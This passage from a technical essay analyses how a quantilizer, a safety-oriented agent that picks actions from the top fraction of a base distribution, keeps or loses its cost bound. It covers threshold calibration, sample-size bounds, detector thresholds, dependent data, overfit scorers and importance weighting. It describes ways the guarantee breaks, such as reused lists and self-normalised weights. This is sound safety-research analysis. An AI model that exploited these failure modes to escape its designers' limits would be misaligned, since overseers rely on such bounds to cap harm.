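| Average of the two | 0.01 | 5,025 |

The agent can't choose its market, so in the quiet market it keeps drawing trades until one passes the threshold, and its cost factor there is 10,000. If the base cost is the same in both markets, the overall bound is 5,025 times the base cost. A larger calibration sample would not help, because the threshold is already exact for the mixture.

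In a calibration sample of 1,000 trades, 500 from each market, about ten clear the threshold, and there is a 95% chance that none of them comes from the quiet market. The designer would notice this only by counting how many trades from each market clear it.

A pooled threshold would be much safer if the agent could decline to act. It could then draw a market and a trade together and accept only pairs that clear the threshold. The cost factor for pairs would be 100, and almost all the accepted trades would come from the busy market. People who select training data for language models can skip prompts in the same way. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes selecting either the highest-scoring response to each prompt or the highest-scoring responses overall. An assistant that has to answer every prompt can't use the second method to skip the hard ones.

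Scores from current reward models differ enough between prompts for this to matter. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) points out that adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves the ranking of its responses unchanged but can change which responses clear a common threshold. Reward models are commonly trained on pairwise comparisons of responses to the same prompt, which do not determine that constant. In tests of eighteen released scorers on HelpSteer, a set of responses that people rated for helpfulness, differences between prompts accounted for 45% to 65% of the variation in scores, compared with 26% of the variation in the human ratings.

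The differences between markets in the two-market example are no larger than these. If utilities are normally distributed with the same spread in both markets, the tail masses in the table imply that the means differ by about 1.7 standard deviations. Differences between markets then account for about 41% of the total variation.

Reusing one threshold across many prompts can be worse. Suppose the average scores of prompts follow a normal distribution, as do the scores of responses to each prompt, and each source accounts for half the variance. If the threshold is set at the top 1% of pooled scores, only about 0.05% of responses to a prompt with a typical average score exceed it, so the cost factor is about 2,000. For the lowest-scoring sixth of prompts, the factor exceeds 110,000. Real scores won't follow this model exactly, especially in the far tail.

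The overall rate can look stable despite these problems. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that for five of six reward models, a threshold that kept 30% of responses on one half of HelpSteer kept between 26% and 35% on the other half. These are averages over many prompts, so there could still be prompts for which almost no responses pass.

Subtracting each prompt's average score before setting the threshold removes part of the problem. In the *Poolwise* experiments, this reduced the helpfulness of the selected responses for all six main models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The loss came from selecting different prompts, since the ranking within each prompt stayed the same, so an agent that has to answer every prompt doesn't lose helpfulness this way. Subtraction still leaves differences in spread, so a prompt whose scores vary little may have almost no responses above the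 common threshold. A separate threshold for each context avoids this, but every context then needs its own calibration sample. Batch selection doesn't need these samples, because it compares only actions drawn for the current decision.

### Reusing the retained actions

A designer might skip the later draws by keeping the k best calibration actions and choosing one of them at random for each decision. For the first decision, this is the same as batch selection. With the top 10 of 1,000, the cost factor is at most 100 when averaged over calibration samples, which is lower than the reused threshold's 111.

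But the realised guarantee no longer holds. Once the designer has drawn the list, the agent takes each action on it with probability 1/10, no matter how rare the action is under γ. An action with a base probability of one in a million becomes 100,000 times as likely. Under a smooth base distribution, the cost factor is infinite for every list, just as it is for a rule that always takes the same action.

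Suppose an agent makes 1,000 trades, and the crash trade is again the most profitable.

| Agent | Chance of at least one crash | Expected crashes if there is at least one | Expected crashes overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact 0.01-quantilizer | 9.5% | About 1 | 0.1 |
| Fixed list, top 10 of 1,000 | 0.1% | About 100 | 0.1 |

The expected harm is the same, but the fixed list concentrates it in one calibration sample in a thousand. If the operator shut the agent down after its first crash, the fixed list would cause far less expected harm, because it is much less likely to cause a first crash. But if the agent runs unattended, or the harm takes months to appear, an operator with a bad list would face about 100 crashes and a loss of $1 billion.

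When harm comes from repetition, the fixed list gives no bound on the agent's cost, even on average. An agent with ten possible actions must repeat one within eleven decisions, while independent draws from a smooth base distribution would almost never produce the same action twice. If making exactly the same trade twice causes the harm, the cost is close to zero under the base distribution but not for the agent. Other traders could also learn the ten trades and prepare for them. The cost of an action would then depend on the list, which violates the condition required by the cost bound for batch selection.

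## How many samples does it take to estimate the threshold well enough?

With about 900 calibration actions, a designer can be 95% sure that a threshold aimed at the top 1% has a cost factor of at most 200. Proving the same guarantee with the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, the best-known inequality for sampled distributions, takes about 60,000 actions because it gives a looser bound on the sampling error in the tail.

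Both figures assume that the calibration actions are independent draws from γ and that the designer fixed the utility function before seeing them. If either assumption fails, 900 actions can be far too few.

### What counts as accurate

The cost factor is 1/P, so the designer needs P to differ from q by only a small fraction of q. If P is half of q, the cost factor doubles, whether q is 10% or 0.1%. An error of a fixed number of percentage points matters more when q is small. If P is 0.5 percentage points below q, the cost factor rises from 10 to about 10.5 when q is 10%, and from 100 to 200 when q is 1%. When q is 0.5%, the same error makes P zero, so there is no bound.

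The error in the threshold's utility value, unlike the error in its tail mass, depends on the density of utilities at the threshold. Luo and Larson (2024), in *An Empirical Quantile Estimation Approach to Nonlinear Optimization Problems with Chance Constraints*, use a theorem under which this error is roughly √(q(1 − q)/N) divided by that density. With 1,000 calibration trades and q = 0.01, the numerator is about 0.0031, so the typical error is about $31 if the density is 0.0001 per dollar of profit, and about $3,100 if the density is a hundred times lower. The typical error in tail mass is 0.31 percentage points in both cases, so the two thresholds are equally safe. Achieving the same accuracy in dollars would take 10,000 times as many trades in the second case, with no benefit to the cost bound.

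Only a tail mass below target endangers that bound, and it arises when the sample happens to contain too many high-scoring actions.

### One problem, three calculations

Suppose the designer wants the top 1% and uses the k-th largest of N calibration utilities as the threshold, with k = N/100. The designer also requires a 95% chance that P is at least 0.5%, so that the cost factor is at most 200.

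The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality limits the largest gap, over all utility values, between the share of the sample below a value and the true share under γ. *Explicit confidence bands and intervals for distribution functions and their derivatives* (2026) gives it in the final form, due to Pascal Massart: the chance that the gap exceeds d is at most 2e^(−2Nd²). For errors in one direction, the factor of 2 disappears. Exactly 1% of the sample lies at or above the threshold, so a gap of at most 0.005 guarantees that P is at least 0.005. The designer therefore needs:

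e^(−2N × 0.005²) = 0.05, which gives N = ln 20 / 0.00005 ≈ 59,900

A Chernoff bound works directly with the event that causes the failure. P falls below 0.5% only if at least k calibration actions land in the top 0.5% of γ, where the expected number is k/2. The bound says that a binomial count with mean μ reaches twice its mean with probability at most (e/4)^μ. This equals 0.05 when μ is about 7.75, so N = 7.75/0.005, or about 1,550. In general, to keep P from falling more than a fraction ε below q, except with probability δ, it is enough to have:

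N = 2 log(1/δ) / (q ε²)

This simpler formula is slightly loose and gives about 2,400 for the same problem.

The exact calculation uses the same binomial sum that gives the Beta law for P. With N = 800 and k = 8, the chance that at least eight actions land in the top 0.5% is 5.07%, just over the limit. With N = 900 and k = 9, the chance that at least nine do is 4.0%. A very loose threshold is also unlikely with 900 actions, since the chance that P exceeds 2% is below 1%.

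Stricter limits on the cost factor need far larger samples. The table keeps the target at the top 1% and the confidence at 95%.

| Highest acceptable cost factor | DKW inequality | Chernoff bound | Exact binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60,000 | 1,600 | 900 |
| 125 | 370,000 | 13,000 | 6,200 |
| 111 | 1,500,000 | 56,000 | 26,000 |

### Why a bound on the whole distribution is wasteful

The DKW inequality gives the same error bound at every point of the distribution, although the share below a point is hardest to estimate near the median. Bartl and Mendelson (2023) start from this fact in *On a variance dependent Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality*. If a share F of the distribution lies below some point, the share of N samples below it has variance F(1 − F)/N. The variance is 0.25/N at the median and 0.0099/N at the start of the top 1%, about 25 times smaller.

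With 60,000 sampled actions, the standard deviation of the sampling error is 0.2 percentage points at the median but only 0.04 at the top 1%. The 0.5-point error that the inequality allows is therefore about twelve standard deviations at the top 1%. For 95% of such samples, the cost factor is below about 107, but the inequality guarantees only a bound of 200.

The inequality gives no cost bound when the sample is small. *Inference for quantile-parametrized families via CDF confidence bands* (2025) notes that its confidence band has the same width throughout the distribution. With 900 actions and 95% confidence, the band extends 4.5 percentage points to either side, so around a sample tail of 1% it includes zero.

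DKW overstates the number of samples required by more as q shrinks. For a fixed relative error, its sample size scales as 1/q², while the other two scale as 1/q. For the top 0.1% and a cost factor of at most twice the target, DKW requires about 6 million sampled actions and the exact calculation about 9,000.

A bound on all thresholds at once is useful when a designer tries several values of q on one calibration sample and keeps the one that earns the most. The calculation for a single threshold, fixed in advance, doesn't cover this choice. Bartl and Mendelson show that a bound can cover nearly all thresholds while letting the error at each one shrink with its own standard deviation. This adds a factor of order log log N, which is about 1.9 for a thousand actions and 2.6 for a million. They also prove that no method can avoid this factor, though they leave its constants unspecified. *Inference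 for quantile-parametrized families* describes a practical band of this kind, by Lutz Dümbgen and Jon Wellner, that can be much narrower than the DKW band at both ends of the distribution.

### What detector thresholds show

Engineers solve the same estimation problem when they choose a detector's alarm threshold. The detector scores each observation and raises an alarm if the score exceeds the threshold, so the false-alarm rate is the tail mass above the threshold under normal conditions.

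Umsonst and colleagues calculate how many samples are needed to keep this rate within one percentage point of a 5% target, with 95% confidence. They get 18,460 samples with the DKW inequality, 2,180 with the Beta law, and 4,239 with a method that uses only the mean and variance of the tail mass. They then simulated 1,000 thresholds for each of two score distributions, one of them heavy-tailed. With 2,180 samples, the rate fell outside the one-point margin for 4.2% of thresholds in one distribution and 2.4% in the other, both below the 5% allowed. With 18,460 samples, it never did, so most of those samples were unnecessary.

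For a quantilizer, a band of plus or minus one percentage point around a 5% target would keep the cost factor between about 17 and 25. The same band around a 1% target would include a tail mass of zero, so the designer has to shrink the band along with q.

Setting the threshold by the raw sample share fails about half the time, as the previous section's figures suggest. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 points each and chose thresholds whose false-positive rate on the sample was at most 5%. Only about half of these thresholds kept the true rate below 5%, and cross-validation did no better. To choose a stricter threshold, they use the exact binomial sum rather than general concentration inequalities, which they judge too conservative.

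The binomial sum gives a realised guarantee for one threshold. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) constructs one that covers every threshold at once. The gap between average and realised guarantees also appears in practice. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) reports average miss rates at or just below target in all 18 settings tested, but the detection rate varied between calibration splits with a standard deviation of about one percentage point, so a single split could miss more fires than intended.

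Many results for detectors cannot be applied unchanged to quantilizers, because the errors to avoid are usually opposite. A detector raises too many false alarms if its tail mass is too large, while a quantilizer loses its cost bound if its tail mass is too small. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, calculates the minimum number of defect-free images needed to support a false-alarm limit with 95% confidence.

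| False-alarm limit | Fewest calibration images |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Each minimum sets the threshold at the highest calibration score. For the 1% limit, the rule fails only if all 299 images fall outside the top 1%, which has probability 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. If a quantilizer's designer used this rule with 299 actions, the cost factor would exceed 200 for 78% of calibration samples.

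If the threshold is the highest sampled score, more data makes a quantilizer more dangerous, even though it makes a detector safer. The chance that the tail mass P falls below 0.5% is 1 − 0.995^N, which stays below 5% only if N is at most 10. Ten actions are enough for the cost bound alone, but the average tail mass is then 1/11, or about 9%, so the agent gives up much of its performance. The designer needs hundreds of actions to both aim at the top 1% and keep the bound.

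*Towards Computational Provenance* (2026) describes a test for hidden signals in generated text. The test's threshold is the highest of 512 calibration scores. On average, the score of a new text with no signal exceeds this threshold with probability at most 1/513, which is what a detector needs. Setting a quantilizer's threshold by the same rule could make its average cost factor infinite, even though the rule would look natural there.

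To guarantee with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate stays below 10%, Deng sets the threshold at the ninth-highest of 150 image scores instead of the fifteenth. This threshold is conservative, and average false-alarm rates in the main tests were only between 4.8% and 6.8%. A 95% guarantee still allows some failures, and in a second data set, one of six calibrated thresholds had a rate of 12.3%.

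### Estimating the tail mass is harder than drawing from the tail

An agent can draw from above a threshold without knowing the tail mass P, because it only has to compare each draw with the threshold. To know the cost factor, it has to estimate P, which takes many more draws.

Block and Shetty (2026) prove a general version of this gap in *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence*. They consider a target distribution whose probabilities are known only up to a *normalising constant*, the number that makes them add up to 1. Their agent can draw from a base distribution and compute each draw's unnormalised density ratio. They compare how many draws the agent needs to estimate the constant with how many it needs to produce one sample from the target.

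To apply this to a quantilizer, give each action a weight of 1 if it clears the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. The quantilizer takes an acceptable action with probability γ(a)/P, so the normalising constant is the tail mass P. With P close to q, their results become:

- Estimating P to within a relative error of ε takes of the order of log(1/δ)/(qε²) draws, where δ is the chance of failure.
- Producing one action from a distribution within ε of the exact quantilizer's takes of the order of (1/q) log(1/ε) draws.

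The estimation result agrees with the Chernoff bound, and the sampling result has the same form as Block and Polyanskiy's for rejection sampling. For q = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, sampling a near-exact action takes 461 draws, while estimating P with a relative standard deviation of 1% takes about a million. Making ε ten times smaller adds about 230 draws for sampling and multiplies the number needed for estimation by 100.

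A quantilizer needs only one acceptable action to sample, and each further draw makes it less likely that the agent still has none. But an estimate of P depends on the number of acceptable draws, and a count of about k has a relative standard deviation of about 1/√k. Batch selection requires this estimation at every decision.

A designer who already has a threshold can estimate P as the fraction of fresh draws that exceed it, which also takes about 1/(qε²) draws. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) does the equivalent for detectors, measuring each threshold's error rate on separate sequences.

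Block and Shetty offer an estimator whose required number of samples can grow as 1/ε instead of 1/ε², but it guards tightly only against underestimating the constant P. An underestimate is harmless because it only makes a designer overstate the cost factor. Overestimating P is dangerous, and for a quantilizer their theorem allows an estimate as high as about 1, which would lead the designer to believe that the agent was as safe as an imitator.

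### When calibration actions depend on one another

Consecutive trades by one person, or successive states of a simulation, often resemble each other, so they cause a milder form of the same problem as near-copies.

Umsonst and colleagues tested this with a detector that keeps a running total, so each score depends on the one before. They used the same target and the same 2,180 samples but took them in sequence, and 34.1% of the thresholds missed the band, compared with the 5% allowed. With 18,460 samples, only 0.3% missed it, but the authors warn that the larger size carries no guarantee for dependent data either.

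A common correction replaces N with an *effective sample size*, the number of independent draws that would give about the same accuracy. Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Deterministic Denominator Design for Localized Tamed Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, use one to bound the error of thresholds set from a short pilot run of a sampling algorithm. If ten consecutive trades give about as much accuracy as one independent trade, a designer needs about 9,000 trades instead of 900. This ratio is hard to know. Zhou and Chen assume an effective sample size, and *Uniform Chernoff and Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz-type inequalities for Markov chains and related processes* (2012) assumes that the process's dependence on its past fades at some minimum rate.

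The recorded data cannot fully replace such an assumption. *A data-dependent DKW inequality for regenerative Markov chains* (Jerison, 2026) gives an error bound for processes that occasionally restart from a fresh, independent state. The recorded restarts determine most of the bound, but one term still needs an advance guarantee about how long the process can go between restarts. In Jerison's example, a process hardly ever crosses between two regions that each have about half the total probability. A long run inside one region shows frequent restarts and looks well mixed, but it contains no information about the other region.

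For a quantilizer, this could leave the threshold much too high. Suppose the calibration run covers only a region with base probability m, and the threshold is exact within that region. If no action outside the region exceeds the threshold, the true tail mass is qm, so the cost factor is 1/(qm). With q = 0.01, that factor is 200 when m = 0.5 and 10,000 when m = 0.01. A longer run doesn't help unless it leaves the region.

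Picking actions at random from a long record removes much of the short-range dependence. Umsonst and colleagues did this with about 13,600 detector scores from a laboratory heating system, for nine target rates between 1% and 5%. At most 4.77% of the thresholds missed the band. However, they tested each threshold on the rest of the same record. The result shows that random picks represent the record well, but thresholds could pass the same test even if the record missed half the distribution.

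### When the scorer has seen the calibration sample

All the sample sizes above assume that the utility function doesn't depend on the calibration actions. Training a scorer on those actions and then using their scores to set the threshold breaks this assumption, often in a way that weakens the quantilizer's guarantee. The scorer may overfit and give some training actions higher scores than equally good new ones. The threshold is then too high for new actions, so a smaller fraction of them pass than intended.

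Suppose a trade's profit is the sum of a predictable part and luck, both normally distributed, with luck accounting for a third of the variance. The scorer memorises the profit of every calibration trade, luck included, but can predict only the predictable part for a new trade. If the threshold is set at the top 1% of calibration scores, about 0.22% of new trades score above it, so the cost factor is about 460 instead of 100. A larger calibration sample doesn't correct this if the scorer memorises the larger sample too.

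Choosing from a short list of scorers is much less harmful. If a designer compares 1,000 fixed scorers on the calibration sample and keeps one, the failure chance allowed for each scorer must be 1,000 times smaller so that the guarantee holds whichever one is kept. In the Chernoff bound, this replaces ln 20 with ln 20,000 and raises the required sample size from about 1,550 to about 5,130.

A trained model, however, comes from an enormous family of possible scorers. *A uniform Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality* (2023) studies bounds that hold for a whole family of scores at once, and gives an example in which the number of features grows exponentially with the sample size. With probability at least 99%, some feature in that example takes a low value at *every* sampled point by chance. A threshold based on such a feature would be a poor guide to new points.

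Splitting the data avoids the problem. Tong and colleagues randomly divide the examples whose error rate they want to control, train the scorer on one half and set the threshold with the other. Bates and colleagues also keep training and calibration data apart. The threshold remains valid even if the scorer is inaccurate, as long as the scorer stays fixed during calibration. Zhou and Chen note that their error bound applies directly after such a split, but that reusing the pilot data would require a separate proof. A designer who trains a scorer therefore needs 900 calibration actions in addition to the training data.

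## What changes when the samples come from a different distribution?

A designer who has samples from another distribution can still estimate the threshold by weighting each action according to how likely it is under γ. This can take far fewer samples than drawing from γ, but it can also put the threshold much too high, and the usual checks may not reveal the error. In the example below, the same 500 actions give a cost factor of about 10,000 with one standard way of totalling the weights and about 100 with another.

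### Why sample elsewhere

The base distribution γ may rarely produce high-utility actions. A designer has to draw 100,000 actions from γ, on average, to see ten from the top 0.01%. A distribution that favours high scores would produce them much sooner. Sometimes the designer only has samples from another distribution. For example, a company may have kept a million responses from a language model tuned for high scores, but none from the pretrained model it wants to use as γ.

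*Importance sampling* estimates something about one distribution using draws from another, called the *proposal*. If the proposal produces action a with probability π(a), the action's *importance weight* is w(a) = γ(a)/π(a). An action that the proposal produces ten times as often as γ does has a weight of 0.1.

The designer has to compute both probabilities. This is easy when both distributions are language models, since each assigns a probability to any response. It is harder when γ stands for human traders, because the designer then needs a model of the traders, and errors in that model's probabilities cause errors in the weights.

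Long actions cause a further problem because their weights are products of many ratios. If the tuned model makes each token in a 200-token response slightly less likely, so that every ratio is 1.05, the response has a weight of about 17,000. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) warns that the variance of its weighted estimates grows exponentially with the number of steps.

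### Two ways to total the weights

The *plain* estimate of the tail mass at a threshold t is:

plain estimate = (1/N) × Σ w(aᵢ), summed over the sampled actions with utility at least t

The weighted estimate is correct on average for any fixed threshold t. The proposal produces action a with probability π(a), and π(a) × w(a) = γ(a), so the estimate's expected value is the base probability of all actions at or above t. This requires the proposal to give some probability to every such action that γ can produce.

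The *self-normalised* estimate divides by the total weight of the sample, whereas the plain estimate divides by N. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) explains that people use it when they know the weights only up to a constant factor, which cancels in the division. The self-normalised estimate also stays between 0 and 1, while the plain one can exceed 1. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found that the self-normalised estimate, although biased, did at least as well as the plain one in tests of error across the whole distribution.

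To set a threshold, the designer ranks the sampled actions by utility and adds up their weights from the top down. The threshold is the utility at which the running total reaches qN for plain weights, or q times the sample's total weight for self-normalised weights. If every weight is 1, both rules give the k-th largest utility, with k = qN.

### A sample that misses most of the base distribution

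Suppose the top 1% of γ consists of aggressive trades, and the proposal, a tuned trading model, makes aggressive trades 99.9% of the time. Within each kind of trade, the proposal has the same distribution as γ. An aggressive trade then has a weight of 0.01/0.999, or about 0.01, and an ordinary trade has a weight of 0.99/0.001, or 990.

The chance that 500 draws include no ordinary trade is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. In that case, all 500 weights are equal and sum to just over 5.

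| | Self-normalised weights | Plain weights |
|---|---|---|
| Running total needed for q = 0.01 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Sampled actions at or above the threshold | 5 | 500 |
| True tail mass | About 0.01% | About 1% |
| Cost factor | About 10,000 | About 100 |

The self-normalised rule treats the top 1% of aggressive trades as the top 1% of all trades. Dividing by the total weight assumes that the sample represents all of γ, when it represents only 1% of it. The plain rule, which doesn't rely on that assumption, adds weights until they total 5. This takes all 500 trades, so the threshold falls at the lowest-scoring one, almost exactly where the top 1% of all trades begins.

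The other 39% of samples contain at least one ordinary trade. The aggressive trades then have a total weight just under 5, and under either rule the threshold drops to the best ordinary trade in the sample. If the sample has only one ordinary trade, the tail mass averages about 50%, so the agent is safe but not much better than an imitator.

The usual diagnostics can miss the dangerous case. Because all 500 weights are equal, their sample variance is zero and the effective sample size appears to be 500. *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* uses a bootstrap interval around a self-normalised quantile as a baseline method, but here the bootstrap would only resample the same aggressive trades.

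 That 2023 paper also has to estimate the weights themselves, which adds another source of error.

Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the sample variance is unreliable in general. For any tolerance, there is a sample size by which the variance will probably have fallen below it, and that size is the same however far apart the two distributions are. They suggest averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated samples instead, and trusting the estimate if this average is below, say, 0.01. In the trading case, the share is 0.002 in a sample with no ordinary trades but averages about 0.35 over many samples, so the check works if the designer can draw that many. Chatterjee and Diaconis also give a counterexample much like this one, in which samples from the proposal land in the important region so rarely that even the average is misleadingly low.

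The average weight is a simpler check, since its expected value is 1 and in the bad sample it is 0.01. A designer who knows the weights only up to a constant factor can use neither this check nor the plain estimate.

### Which omissions are dangerous

Suppose a large sample contains nothing from certain parts of γ. Let m be the base probability of the missing actions above the resulting threshold, and let n be that of the missing actions below it. The threshold's true tail mass is then:

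- plain weights: P = q + m
- self-normalised weights: P = q + (1 − q)m − qn

With plain weights, omitting actions from the sample can only raise the tail mass, which lowers the cost factor. If the proposal never produces half of the top 1%, the designer lowers the threshold until the actions that do appear account for 1% of γ. The true tail mass is then 1.5%, and the cost factor is 67. Self-normalised weights give nearly the same result here, because the missing actions lie above the threshold. They become dangerous when the sample omits ordinary, low-scoring actions, as in the trading case, where n is 0.99 and P is 0.0001. Proposals that favour high scores tend to omit those actions.

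Plain weights also limit how often a threshold can be badly wrong, whatever the proposal distribution. The tail mass can be x or less only if the plain estimate at the point where the top x begins is at least q. That estimate is never negative and averages at most x, so by Markov's inequality it reaches q with probability at most x/q. The chance of a cost factor at least c times the target is therefore at most 1/c. In the trading case, this caps the chance of a factor above 5,000 at 2%, compared with about 59% for self-normalised weights.

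If the sample's total weight is less than qN, the plain rule gives no threshold. The safe response is then to accept every action, which makes the agent an imitator.

This protection depends on adding the weights from the top down. A designer could instead estimate the share of γ below a threshold and subtract it from 1, but the result would usually differ because the weights in a sample rarely average exactly 1. The quantile estimator of Chandak and colleagues works from the bottom up and chooses the lowest sampled value at which the estimated share reaches the desired level. In the bad trading sample, the estimated share never rises above about 1%, so no sampled trade reaches the 99% level. If the designer responded by setting the threshold above every sampled trade, the cost factor would have no useful limit.

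### How large weights limit accuracy

At a fixed threshold with tail mass P, the variance of the plain estimate is:

variance = (P × w̄ − P²)/N

Here w̄ is the average weight of the actions an exact quantilizer would take, so it can't exceed the largest weight among actions above the threshold. Actions below the threshold don't affect the variance, however large their weights.

Drawing from γ makes every weight 1 and gives the ordinary binomial variance. In the trading case, w̄ is about 0.01, so 500 draws give a relative standard deviation of 0.14%. Drawing from γ would take about 49 million trades to reach the same precision. With self-normalised weights, the usual large-sample formula gives a relative standard deviation of about 140%, because the rare ordinary trades, which have weights of 990, now add to the variance.

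The variance is zero if the proposal draws only actions above the threshold, each with probability γ(a)/P. That proposal is the quantilizer itself, so a designer who could sample from it would already have solved the problem. It is still a useful guide, because a good proposal spreads its draws over the top fraction in the same proportions as γ.

A proposal can be poor even if it often samples from the top fraction. Suppose it gives the best half of the top 1% a total probability of 0.0001, compared with 0.005 under γ, so that each of those actions has a weight of 50. With 500 draws and q = 0.01, the running total of weights has to reach only 5, so a single such action sets the threshold. This happens in about 5% of samples. In those samples, the cost factor is at least 200 and its median is at least 400. Its average is infinite if the base distribution is smooth, as it is when a designer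 uses the single highest score as the threshold.

Individual weights therefore need to be small compared with qN. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) prove a precise version of this condition in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*. In a quantilizer's terms, as a tail event becomes rarer, the ratio of the plain estimate to the true probability P approaches 1 if and only if w(a)/(PN) shrinks to zero, where a is an action drawn from the exact quantilizer. They also show that a growing number of draws in the tail is necessary but not always sufficient.

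### How many draws are enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the number of draws required is roughly the exponential of the KL divergence of the target distribution from the proposal, provided the logarithm of the density ratio varies little under the target. For a quantilizer and draws from γ, that logarithm is constant because every action the quantilizer takes has a density ratio of 1/q. The divergence is therefore log(1/q), and the required number of draws is of the order of 1/q, or 100 for the top 1%. With far fewer draws, the sample will probably contain nothing from the top fraction.

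The theorem gives the scale of the sample size at which estimation starts to work, but its error bound for larger samples is loose. For a quantilizer, the bound on the average error shrinks as (qN)^(−1/4). At q = 0.01, the bound falls to 10% of the estimated quantity's root-mean-square size at a million draws, while the variance formula shows that about 10,000 draws are enough for that accuracy.

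With another proposal, the number of draws each estimator needs depends on a different divergence. For the plain estimate of a tail mass, the target is γ restricted to the tail, which is the quantilizer. In the trading case, its divergence from the proposal is 0.001, so even a few draws give a good estimate. For the self-normalised estimate, the target is the whole of γ, and the divergence is about 6.8. Its exponential is about 880, which exceeds the 500 draws in the example. This is again only a rough guide to the number of draws needed, and reducing the chance of seeing no ordinary trade to 1% takes about 4,600.

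Chatterjee and Diaconis also prove a general form of the trading failure. With too few draws, there is an event whose self-normalised estimated probability is probably exactly 1, whatever its true probability. In the bad trading sample, that event is an aggressive trade, which has a true probability of 1%.

Block and Shetty replace the divergence with *coverage*, the share of the target's probability on actions that the target takes at least M times as often as the proposal. They average coverage over all levels from zero to M and find how large M must be to make this average small. The required number of draws is proportional to that M divided by the permitted relative error. For plain weights, their theorem requires the proposal to cover only the quantilizer's actions, but for self-normalised weights the proposal must also cover γ, because the denominator is an estimate too. In the trading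 case, the largest density ratio is about 1 for the quantilizer and 990 for γ, so the guarantee for self-normalised weights takes roughly a thousand times as many draws as the one for plain weights.

These results can apply even when the variance is infinite. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) describes a rare-event problem in which the mean squared error is infinite but the KL divergence is finite, so a finite sample can still give a small average error. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) makes the same point and identifies quantities that the method will probably estimate badly if the sample is too small. For a quantilizer whose draws come from γ, it doesn't matter whether we use the variance or the divergence, because both give a scale of 1/q.

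How many draws a good proposal can save depends on the shape of the top fraction. Beh and colleagues consider a case where γ is a normal distribution in many dimensions and the rare event lies beyond a flat boundary. With the best normal proposal, the divergence approaches about 0.42 as the event becomes rarer, while direct sampling needs many more than 1/P draws. But the divergence grows without limit if the error in the proposal's direction doesn't shrink as the event becomes rarer. Beh and colleagues also find that the best normal proposal's weights have heavy tails, and conjecture that direct sampling may converge faster once there are enough draws for both methods to work.

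### Confidence bounds from another policy's data

Researchers in *off-policy evaluation* use records of one decision rule, or policy, to estimate how another would perform. Some of their methods give confidence bounds on tail probabilities and quantiles.

*Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification* (Bourigault and Bourigault, 2026) considers an operator who wants evidence that at most 1% of requests will exceed a cost budget under a new rule for choosing which language model answers. It compares bounds that sum the weights of requests above the budget, an approach from *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (2022), with bounds that use only the weights of requests below it. In a family of cases with rarely logged actions, recording only the weights below the budget increases the required sample size by a factor of order (1 − q)/q for a tail of probability q.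 This factor is 99 for a 1% tail, and no method of processing those records can avoid the increase.

The difference also appeared on RouterBench, a collection of 36,481 prompts with the results of five models. For a 5% tail, with each model logged equally often, bounds from above needed about 1,900 records to certify a rule 90% of the time, while bounds from below needed about 26,700. For a 1% tail, bounds from above needed 8,600 records, while bounds from below did not reach the 90% rate within 300,000. An operator who has kept only summaries from below can recover the better bound by also storing the sum of the weights and the sum of their squares.

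Their operator needs an upper limit on the tail mass, while a quantilizer's designer needs a lower one. The inequality behind their bounds works in both directions. With confidence 1 − α, the tail mass of a threshold fixed in advance is at least:

plain estimate − √(2S²ℓ/N) − 7Wℓ/(3(N − 1)), with ℓ = ln(2/α)

Here W is the largest possible weight above the threshold, and S² is the sample variance of the weights, with actions below the threshold given weight zero. Suppose the true tail mass is 1% and the designer wants to show with 95% confidence that it is at least 0.5%. The table gives the number of draws at which a typical sample is enough to show this, if all actions above the threshold have the same weight.

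| Weight of each action above the threshold | Draws needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 59,000 |
| 1 | 5,900 |
| 0.1 | 560 |

The middle row is for samples drawn from γ, where the exact binomial calculation requires only about 900 samples. But that calculation doesn't apply to unequal weights, and a good proposal distribution reduces the number of samples needed by more than the looser inequality increases it.

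Bounds on the whole distribution can't show this benefit. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021) prove a weighted version of the DKW inequality in which the required sample grows with the square of the largest weight over *all* actions. Weights average 1 under the proposal, so the largest is at least 1. Even if it is exactly 1, the inequality requires about 1.4 million draws to limit the error to half a percentage point with 95% confidence. In the trading case, where the largest weight is 990, it requires more than a trillion. The paper's guarantees for risk measures don't extend to quantiles, but this matters little here because the cost bound needs only the tail mass.

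Chandak and colleagues compute separate confidence intervals at selected points and, because a cumulative distribution never decreases, extend them into a band around the whole distribution. A designer could use such a band to bound the tail mass at any threshold. Their method requires the action probabilities of the policy that produced the logged data, and that policy must give enough probability to every action the new policy might take.

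The designer may not know the largest weight, and may want to keep drawing samples until the bound is good enough, which the fixed-sample inequality doesn't allow. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) gives bounds that hold at every sample size simultaneously and don't require a known maximum weight. The lower bounds require the weighted outcomes to be nonnegative, and the weights above a threshold also meet this condition.

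### Drawing the action

The cost bound also depends on how the agent draws its actions, so an accurate threshold alone doesn't guarantee it. If the agent draws from γ until an action clears the threshold, the cost factor is still 1/P.

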